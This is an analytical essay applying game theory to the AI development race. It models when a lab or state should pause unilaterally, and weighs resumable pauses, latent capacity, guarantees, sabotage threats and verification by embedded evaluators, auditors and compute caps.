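Amodei's "few months" can be modeled as a gap equally likely to be anywhere from 90 days behind to 90 days ahead. A developer that falls back by 28 days, Lifland's estimate for the later milestone, then lowers its chance of finishing first by 28/180, or about 16 percentage points. This lowers its payoff by 15.6 points. Adding 5 points for lost revenue, finance, staff and influence brings P − S to 20.6.

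The belief threshold also needs R − T. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, suppose that a lone racer gains what a lone restrainer loses, and that both sides suffer the same harm, h, whether one of them races or both do. With w for P − S, this gives:

R − T = h − w

q* = w / (w + h − w) = w / h

The threshold, q*, is the competitive loss divided by the harm that joint restraint avoids. If the loss is 20.6 points and the harm is 40 points, q* is 20.6/40, or 51 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

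| Input | Middle value | Favourable value | q* | Unfavourable value | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from restraint | 28 days | 14 days | 32% | 37 days | 64% |
| Largest likely gap between rivals | 90 days | 120 days | 42% | 60 days | 71% |
| Revenue, finance, staff and influence | 5 points | 0 points | 39% | 10 points | 64% |
| Harm avoided if both restrain | 40 points | 80 points | 26% | 20 points | None: racing is always better |

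The harm avoided affects q* most, partly because its range is wide. Halving or doubling it also changes q* more than halving or doubling any other input, since each of the others changes only part of w. With every input at its favourable value, q* is 7 per cent, and with every input at its unfavourable value, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. We therefore can't yet tell whether restraint or racing is the safer choice for these two developers.

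By the same formula, restraint that sacrifices little can still have a high threshold. A delay of two and a half days, the middle of Lifland's range for the pretraining delay, lowers the chance of finishing first by only 1.4 points. But if it avoids only 2 points of harm, q* is still 69 per cent, before counting any lost revenue. Anthropic's delay may have avoided much more harm than that if the time went into better security, but nobody outside the company can tell yet.

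Some of the missing evidence should be fairly easy to get. Anthropic's results as a listed company may show whether it lost customers while its next model was late. OpenAI has published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, partly to help establish a common yardstick of progress. If its rivals published comparable scores, outsiders could work out when each company reached the same level instead of relying on an executive's impression of the gap.

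There is almost no data on what a Chinese company or the Chinese government would lose by slowing down alone. The estimates of the lead cited above all come from Americans, and none of them covers this loss. Between unequal players, restraint is risk dominant only if their two thresholds add up to less than 1, so even a perfect estimate of the American threshold would not be enough without an estimate of the Chinese one.

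## What can reduce the cost of holding back alone?

A party that holds back alone loses because its rival gets ahead in the meantime. Others can shorten the wait, compensate the party for it, or take away some of what the rival gains. In the running example, restraint becomes risk dominant when R + S exceeds T + P. R + S starts at 10 and T + P at 13, so the rise in S and the fall in T must add up to more than 3. The two changes count equally in the formula, but raising S affected the Brown students' choices almost twice as much as lowering T by the same amount.

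### Pausing with the option to resume

The running example assumes that each player chooses once and keeps to its choice for the whole race. A developer that has stopped training can start again when it discovers that its rival is still racing. Suppose it does so after a fraction f of the race, and that payoffs build up evenly over time. Until then the restrainer earns at the rate of S and the racer at the rate of T. Afterwards both race and earn at the rate of P. Their totals are:

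Lone restrainer: fS + (1 − f)P

Lone racer: fT + (1 − f)P

If f is 0.3, the restrainer gets 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 5, or 3.5, and the racer gets 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5, or 5.9. The cost of holding back alone falls from 5 to 1.5, and the gain from matching restraint rises from 2 to 4.1. This makes q* equal to 1.5/(1.5 + 4.1), or about 27 per cent.

| Fraction of the race before the restrainer resumes | S | T | q* |
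|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 7.4 | 61% |
| 1 (never) | 0 | 8 | 71% |

Putting the two totals into the test for risk dominance shows that restraint is the safer choice when:

f < (R − P) / (T − S)

In the example, this limit is five eighths of the way through the race. A restrainer that responds before then doesn't need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back.

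The gap between R and P now matters in its own right, because a racer that is caught loses the benefits of mutual restraint for the rest of the race. When players chose only once, adding 10 to a player's payoff whenever its rival restrained left q* at 71 per cent. With f at 0.3, the same addition lowers q* from 27 to 12 per cent. Shared abundance therefore does more for restraint when each side can see what the other is doing.

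Fast detection can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If T is 12, racing is better without fast detection, whatever the rival does. With f at 0.3, a lone racer gets 7.1, less than the 10 from mutual restraint, and q* is 34 per cent.

The weakest assumption here is that the two players earn the same once both are racing. A developer that has raced alone for months may keep its lead. Suppose that over the last 70 per cent of the race, the early racer earns at a rate of 7 and the late one at a rate of 2, instead of 5 each. The restrainer then gets 1.4 and the racer 7.3, and q* goes back up to 57 per cent. If the first developer to reach some level of capability wins everything, detection helps only when it comes early enough for the restrainer to catch up.

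The fraction f also covers the time a company takes to respond after detection. In a 20-month race, f = 0.3 gives a company six months to notice that its rival is racing, decide what to do, and restart its own training.

### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) that Anthropic had called in June for a way to slow or pause AI development if systems begin to improve themselves faster than society can manage. Anthropic also warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. That autumn, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument at length in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Under his definition of SURA, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies that worry about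 alignment must stop, their employees must quit, and countries that share the worry must restrict AI, whether or not they expect everyone else to keep racing.

Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and wants to protect a fallback that he calls Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) sets out its steps. The careful companies race and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies have already stopped, nobody can carry out this plan.

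SURA in this form sets f at 1 because the restrainer never resumes, and this is where Alexander's objection is strongest. In a later reply, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He compares stopping alone to nuclear disarmament. Everyone might sign a treaty to disarm, he says, but no country should scrap all its weapons while its enemies keep theirs. The comparison fits a company that disbands its research teams much better than one that keeps its chips and staff and could be training again within weeks.

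Irving (2026) has that second kind of company in mind in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. Irving proposes that a frontier lab stop its large training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too, and resume if others don't follow. Staff would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. A company acting alone can define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It can also adjust the pause later to match what others do.

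Irving doesn't think it is necessarily easier to persuade a company to accept such a pause than an unconditional one. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. This is a serious difficulty. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled one model, but released others in between. A competitor that had promised to resume if OpenAI raced could have defended either resuming or staying paused.

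Failing to notice that a rival is racing raises the threshold more than a false alarm does. When f = 0.3, a 20 per cent chance that the restrainer never recognises that its rival is racing raises the threshold from 27 to 37 per cent. A 20 per cent chance that a false alarm ends mutual restraint at the same point in the race raises it to 31 per cent. A company could allow for this by planning to resume on a set date unless its rivals have shown that they stopped. It would then no longer need evidence of racing, which a rival would hide, because rivals that had stopped would have good reason to prove it.

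Anthropic's six-week delay had a planned length. A pause with a planned end limits the loss from holding back alone, without requiring anyone to judge a competitor's conduct. But it gives competitors little reason to respond, because it will end at about the same time whatever they do.

Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes would come from the fallback. He agrees that the world as a whole should both work for the pause and prepare for the fallback, but doubts that every person or group should do both. He disagrees with Alexander about the effect of stopping. He says extreme forms of SURA could damage the fallback, but he expects reasonable ones to help even there, though he isn't certain. He also thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than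 they look. That seems right for companies, since Alexander's second choice and Irving's proposal both have careful developers pause if others do. The remaining question is whether one of them should go first.

Going first is harder to avoid than Plan C implies. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "burning a lead" to mean using an advantage over other developers to slow down without falling behind. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that the lead may be short if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to gain a lead to burn. Vitalik objects that Plan C is functionally the same as racing to beat the bad guys. Any company can believe it is the careful one, so a rule that lets careful companies race will let every company race.

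Pace adds that the second racer may be as dangerous as the first. He imagines a government that learns that a drug cartel plans to overthrow it, and that a militia plans to overthrow it first in order to arrest the cartel. Few governments would accept the militia's plan. Whether this argument applies to AI depends on whether a careful racer adds to the total risk or only replaces a careless one. The LessWrong model and Roussel and colleagues' model differ on the same point.

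Writers also disagree about whether a pause can be reversed. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that development, once stopped, would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects the opposite, arguing that recent progress has come mostly from rising investment and that investors will be hard to bring back once they lose momentum. Both are writing about a general halt. A company that pauses alone runs less risk of being unable to restart, since its rivals keep the market going and show investors what they could gain from a restart, though those investors may prefer to fund the rivals.

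### Keeping the means to race

A developer can restart quickly if it has kept its chips, its staff and some small-scale research. Anthropic had kept these, so its delay probably set it back by days rather than weeks.

States have done something similar with nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite (2003) called it nuclear hedging, in which a state keeps, or seems to keep, the ability to build a bomb with its own technology within a few weeks to a few years. Levite used the idea to help explain why so many governments gave up weapons programmes. Hedging let them stop without being left helpless if a neighbour went ahead. The usual example is Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has an advanced nuclear industry and several tonnes of separated plutonium, all under international inspection.

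Hedging raises S, because a state that turns out to have restrained alone is exposed only until it can build the weapon. But a rival can't easily tell a hedge from a nearly finished weapons programme. Iran enriched uranium well beyond what power stations need, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Tristan Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, argues that a state bargains best with a moderate capacity, enough that others believe it could build a bomb but not so much that they doubt it will refrain.

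In AI too, latent capacity can raise or lower exposure. It lowers exposure only if it shortens the restrainer's response by a larger proportion than it shortens the race. Suppose a race lasts 20 months, and a restrainer needs three months to notice and decide and three more to restart, so that f is 0.3. If spare capacity cuts the restart to one month, f falls to 0.2 and q* falls from 27 to 19 per cent. But the rival also has spare capacity and can use it to start faster. If that shortens the race to ten months, the same four-month response makes f 0.4 and q* 34 per cent. Both sides are then worse protected than if neither had spare capacity.

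Keeping the capacity to race is harder to interpret in AI than in the nuclear case. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a country with a civilian reactor doesn't need a warhead design. An AI company has ordinary commercial reasons to keep everything it would need for a race. The chips that serve customers today can train a model next month, and researchers who have moved to alignment can move back. Small-scale research is the hardest case, because better algorithms found during a pause are progress in the race.

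Irving describes two versions of a pause. In one, a company stops only its large training runs, which leaves it well protected if nobody follows, but competitors may reasonably wonder what it has given up. In the other, it also stops small-scale capabilities research, which makes the pause easier to believe but sets the company back further if nobody follows. A sensible compromise might be to stop the research but keep the chips and staff, which would preserve the option to race without adding to what the company can do when it resumes. The company would still have to let somebody check that the research had stopped.

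### Guarantees and threats

Someone else could promise to cover part of the restrainer's loss, most directly by giving it access to a better model. Suppose a government required the leading company to license its best model, for research as well as products, to any competitor that had paused. S would rise, and T would fall because the racer would lose part of its lead. If each changed by 2 in the running example, q* would drop from 71 to 43 per cent. The racer will resist sharing its model once it is ahead, so the promise is credible only if it is in law or in a binding contract before the pause begins.

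Shared computing power helps a frontier lab less, because a company that stops training keeps its chips but falls behind in models and methods. Public computing power would be more useful to a smaller developer or to a lab that had sold its spare capacity to survive the pause.

Governments could also support a paused company with contracts or loans, at the taxpayer's expense. This raises only S, which would have to rise by more than 3 in the example to make restraint risk dominant. Officials would need to know that the pause was a real sacrifice. A company whose new model had failed its safety tests, or that was short of computing power, might accept payment for a delay it wanted anyway.

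A government willing to go that far could instead bind every company within its borders, so no domestic company would have to hold back alone. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this approach. Each company would give a neutral regulator a safety case, a structured argument that its next step is safe. The companies could keep their secrets from one another and go on competing, as aircraft makers do under aviation regulators.

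States have no higher authority to do the same, but a security guarantee from a stronger ally can raise S for a middle power. American protection, for example, has long made it easier for Japan and South Korea to do without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no stronger country to protect them. Smaller states also have reason to doubt such protection. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

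The two leading powers could still offer each other guarantees. An example from Carlsmith shows how much these might be worth. In it, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. We can score the outcomes by their value to you, with extinction at 0, a world led by your own country at 1, and a world led by the rival at v. We also assume that mutual restraint leads to something halfway between those two worlds, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

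| Value of a world led by the rival (v) | R | T | P | S | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | None: racing is always better |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 46% |

A believable promise that the winner would leave the loser alone raises v. Here it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is the safer choice, even if the danger from AI stayed the same. The promise is hard to believe because the winner could break it at will. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. By then China would have little means of holding the United States to the bargain, so an offer made while the two countries are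 still close would be worth more.

Threats can lower T, the payoff from racing alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI, using methods from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If sabotage reduced T by 2 in the running example, q* would fall to 56 per cent. If it took 2 from anyone who raced, whatever the other side did, P would fall as well and q* would be 43 per cent.

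Carlsmith sees one serious advantage in this arrangement, which is that it can arise from existing rivalries without negotiation. But he considers it dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects. A country holding back alone also has to carry out the threat, at the risk of war, and the longer it has held back, the less likely it is to have the better cyberweapons. In Root's model for RAND, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, so the threat of sabotage doesn't work as a deterrent there.

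The threat may be more useful as a backstop to an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that the parties could build their approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that each could stop the other if the agreement broke down. This lowers T without anybody having to attack first to show that the threat is credible. However, each side would have to leave some of its most valuable property undefended, and its generals would probably object.

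### Finding out sooner

Verification reduces f. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, from an organisation such as the independent evaluator METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models, not only the finished product.
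2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei says embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

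Evaluators inside Anthropic mainly protect its competitors. They can tell OpenAI or Google whether Anthropic is keeping its word, which gives those companies better grounds to hold back. Anthropic's own exposure depends on how soon it would learn that OpenAI or Google was racing, which requires evaluators inside those companies. Letting evaluators into Anthropic therefore barely changes S until others do the same. It may still be worthwhile, because a company that meant to race would be reluctant to let in outsiders who could report it.

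The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps, could bring outside scrutiny to the companies that signed it. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The first firm dates came in December. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

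These duties concern how safe a company's models are, but a company holding back alone needs to know how fast its rivals are building theirs. An auditor could approve every model from a company that was racing. Competitors also couldn't act on the auditors' findings unless the auditors shared them outside the company. For now, the Accord probably does little to reduce the risk of holding back alone. It could do more if the government made it compulsory and auditors also reported on training runs and the computing power used for research. The White House is considering making it compulsory, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

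Audits might even make matters worse. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors will have to rely on contested judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies could then win approval without changing what they do, and a competitor that trusted the approval would take longer to realise it was in a race. The AI Futures Project, which published the argument, prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would also be better for a company holding back alone, because it is easier to see whether others have exceeded a numerical limit than whether they have been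 careful enough.

Evaluators also have to be credible. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, identifies the critical barrier to quick action as widespread distrust of the industry and of the safety advocates who come from inside it. An evaluator that depends on a company for access and income will struggle to persuade that company's competitors, let alone a foreign government.

Most proposals for races between countries start with computing power. Frontier training needs large data centres full of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so a country would struggle to hide a full-scale race. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building world-ending AI. Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) have proposed a treaty of this type, under which the United States and China would jointly halt further progress.

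Algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow the improvement, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Automated research could speed it up, and if it doubled the pace, the project with a tenth of the computing power would need only 13 months. An agreement that covers only chips therefore protects a restrainer for a limited time, unless the limits tighten as algorithms improve.

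A treaty without verification gives no protection against secret work. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification, and ran a huge bioweapons programme for years. Inspectors could look for hidden AI research as well as hidden chips, but Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require frightening in itself. Inspectors would also see valuable secrets. If an international body had to approve each new step in AI development, the United States would assume that anything it showed the body would soon reach China and might end up in a secret Chinese project. The leading country would therefore have to give up part of its lead to get protection.

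So far the two governments have only an arrangement to report incidents, which includes a hotline that Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Each side learns from the hotline only what the other chooses to disclose. No published agreement lets either country inspect the other's data centres, so a government that paused today would have to rely on its own intelligence services to find out whether its rival had paused too.
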